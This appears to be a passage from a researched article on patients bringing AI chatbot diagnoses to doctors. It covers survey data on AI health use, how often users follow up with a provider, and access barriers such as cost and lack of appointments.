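Jeffries reported that two large hospitals, the Mayo Clinic and Cedars-Sinai, are already seeing patients who arrive with a chatbot's diagnosis. Most of the evidence about what happens next comes from anecdotes and surveys. Good measurements of whether these conversations save or add time seem to be lacking.

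In late 2025, Gallup surveyed more than 5,500 US adults. Among those who had used AI for health information, 46% felt more confident when talking to a provider (Raynes and Maese, *Americans Turning to AI to Supplement Healthcare Visits*). About a fifth thought it had helped them avoid unnecessary tests or procedures, though patients can't easily know which tests were unnecessary. The randomized study in the Google Health app also found that people felt better prepared after a structured conversation.

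Sometimes ChatGPT's answer matches the doctor's. *How generative AI in health care is changing patient expectations* (Stingl and Kaplan, 2026) reports that Cybil Sierra Stingl, a resident doctor at Stanford, has more than once heard a patient call it reassuring that ChatGPT "said the same thing". The match probably makes the patient more likely to follow the doctor's advice. But the patient was also using ChatGPT to check the doctor, which is less pleasant for the doctor when the two answers differ.

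Becker's Hospital Review's *Patients are checking physicians against AI, causing frustration* quotes a Dr. Goldman whose patients respond to a recommendation by saying they will ask AI. Goldman's reaction is "Then why are you here?" Some of these patients have questioned vaccines after AI supported their doubts. Mary Mulcahey, who heads sports medicine at Loyola University Medical Center, says models often lack the context to distinguish between injuries that need different treatment, such as different meniscus tears in the knee.

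A chatbot can also change how patients describe their symptoms. Healthcasts' *Navigating clinical care when patients consult ChatGPT first* relates an ophthalmologist's account of a patient who complained of a curtain cutting across their vision, the classic description of a detached retina. The examination was normal, and the patient had a benign condition. The patient then admitted to exaggerating milder visual disturbances because ChatGPT had suggested a detached retina and they were afraid the doctor would miss it. This is a secondhand anecdote on a company blog, but the problem is plausible and hard to detect, especially with a condition like migraine, where a doctor has much less to check the patient's description against than an eye doctor who can look at the retina.

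Showing the doctor the chat, as Dale advises, would have brought this out sooner because the patient's original words would have been on the screen. He considers sharing it especially important when the chatbot and the doctor disagree. But reading a whole conversation could take up much of a short appointment. Answers in the Duke study averaged around 400 words, so five of them would take about eight minutes to read. The patient's own messages are usually much shorter, and they contain what Dale most wants to see.

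When patients share a chatbot's diagnosis may also matter. Seugling (2026), in *Your errors and the chatbot's errors stack up*, describes a JAMA Internal Medicine paper arguing that a clinician's reasoning errors and a chatbot's add up rather than cancel out. If so, a doctor who reads the chatbot's diagnosis first may settle on it too quickly. Patients could reduce this risk by describing the problem in their own words before showing the doctor the chatbot's answer.

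The effect on trust probably depends a good deal on how the doctor reacts. MDLinx's *Gen Z, ChatGPT Health, and the 15-minute visit* advises clinicians to say they are glad the patient is asking questions, and then discuss what applies to that patient. To help preserve trust, it recommends treating AI as a starting point. In *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare*, Pasquini (2026) reports that only 10% of Americans expect AI to improve the relationship between patients and doctors. But that question covers AI in health care generally, including doctors' own use of it, so it doesn't show how patients feel after discussing an AI chat with their doctor.

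### How many users go on to see a doctor

Several surveys asked Americans about AI and health before the July launch of ChatGPT Health, though none was limited to that product. KFF (2026), a health policy research organization, surveyed 1,343 adults in late February and early March. Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam (2026) report Pew's June survey of 3,488 adults in *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*. A second KFF (2026) poll, in May, found that regular use of AI for health had risen from 17% in June 2024.

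| Survey | What it counted | Share of US adults |
|---|---|---|
| Gallup, late 2025 | Have used AI for health information or advice | 25% |
| KFF, February–March 2026 | Used AI for physical or mental health in the past year | 32% |
| KFF, May 2026 | Use AI for health at least monthly | 29% |
| Pew, June 2026 | Ever use chatbots for at least one of eight health reasons | 34% |

Many of these people use chatbots for more than explanations. In a Pew survey, a quarter of all adults, or about three-quarters of those who use chatbots for health, said they use them to figure out what is causing symptoms. Fewer use them to understand laboratory results (20%) or to help decide whether to see a doctor (15%). OpenAI's disclaimer rules out diagnosis, but seeking one is among the most common health uses of chatbots in general.

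In KFF's first poll, 58% of those who had used AI for physical health later followed up with a doctor or other provider. Since 29% of adults had used it this way, roughly 12% of all adults had used it and not followed up. Among people under 30, the figure was 21%. Some of them may not have needed a doctor, since many questions about a cold or a sore knee don't require one. The 58% may also include people who already had an appointment. Only 42% of those who used AI for mental health followed up with a professional.

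Gallup asked more directly whether AI had replaced a visit. Of those who had used it for health in the past 30 days, 14% said its advice had led them to skip one. Gallup estimates that this is 14 million adults, but its percentages suggest fewer. A quarter of about 270 million adults is 67 million, and 14% of that is about 9 million. Either number is large, and it's impossible to tell from the survey how many of the skipped visits were necessary.

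The advice to check the answer also depends on people seeing a need to do so. In KFF's May poll, 56% of adults were at least somewhat confident that they could tell true health information from false when it came from a chatbot, as were 69% of those who used AI for health at least monthly. Wachter doubts that patients can do this, and the Oxford results support his doubt.

### When there is no doctor to ask

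The advice to "ask your doctor" is little help to some users. In KFF's first poll, 19% of those who had used AI for health gave the cost of seeing a provider as a major reason for doing so, and 18% said they had no regular provider or couldn't get an appointment. Each group is about 6% of all adults. KFF didn't report how much the groups overlap, so together they make up about 6% to 12% of adults.

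These problems are more common among young and poor users. Of users under 30, 38% said that lacking a provider or an appointment was a major reason for using AI, compared with 6% of those aged 50 and over. In Gallup's survey, 32% of recent users in households earning less than $24,000 a year had turned to AI because they couldn't pay for a visit, compared with 2% of those earning $180,000 or more. Even so, Pew found that 48% of people with high incomes use chatbots for health, compared with 28% of people with low incomes, so most users are not people who lack access to health care.

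Robert Shpiner of UCLA's medical school accepts that chatbots can be inaccurate but thinks warnings about this ignore why people use them. He wrote that the attraction is "not that the tool is wise but that it is available" (Patient Care Online (2026)). Heedeok Han, a kidney specialist at Columbia, similarly argues in Columbia University's *Paging ‘Dr. ChatGPT’* that patients might go online less if they could reach medical teams more easily.

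Time, as well as money, can keep people from seeing a doctor. The Star's *Why many Americans are turning to AI for health advice* (2026) reports that Rakesia Wilson, an assistant principal in Alabama who sometimes works 70-hour weeks, uses ChatGPT and Microsoft Copilot to decide whether a problem is worth taking time off for. Others have a doctor but feel ignored. Wendy Goldberg, a 79-year-old retired lawyer in Los Angeles, asked her doctor how much protein she should eat and got generic advice that included quitting smoking, though she doesn't smoke (Khaleej Times' *Frustrated by the medical system, patients turn to AI* (2026)). In Gallup's survey, 21% of recent users had turned to AI because a provider had dismissed or ignored them in the past, a larger share than cited cost or access.

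Wachter told Perrone that the alternative to a chatbot is often "nothing, or the patient winging it", and he thinks that people who use the tools responsibly can get useful information. His argument is reasonable for questions like Goldberg's about protein. It is weaker for new symptoms, because the Oxford participants who used a search engine or a public health website, which are also free, did better at identifying conditions than those who used a chatbot.

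Patients told to "ask your doctor" may also be able to ask someone cheaper and easier to reach. A pharmacist can answer many questions about medications without an appointment. Federally funded health centers in the US charge according to income, and some insurers and clinics run nurse advice lines. A patient could ask ChatGPT which of these to contact about a problem and what to say. In an emergency, nearly all US hospitals with an emergency department must examine and stabilize a patient who can't pay, although they can still send a bill. Dale hopes chatbots will be linked to virtual visits, which would also help, but someone would still have to pay for the visits.

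The chatbot's mistakes also do more harm to patients who lack good insurance or ready access to a doctor. In the Mount Sinai tests, ChatGPT Health often recommended a doctor's visit for patients who could have stayed at home. Such a visit may take an afternoon for someone with good insurance, but an uninsured or poorly insured patient may spend a week's wages on it or learn to ignore the next recommendation. If ChatGPT Health misses something serious, a doctor may still catch it, but only if the patient has an appointment soon.
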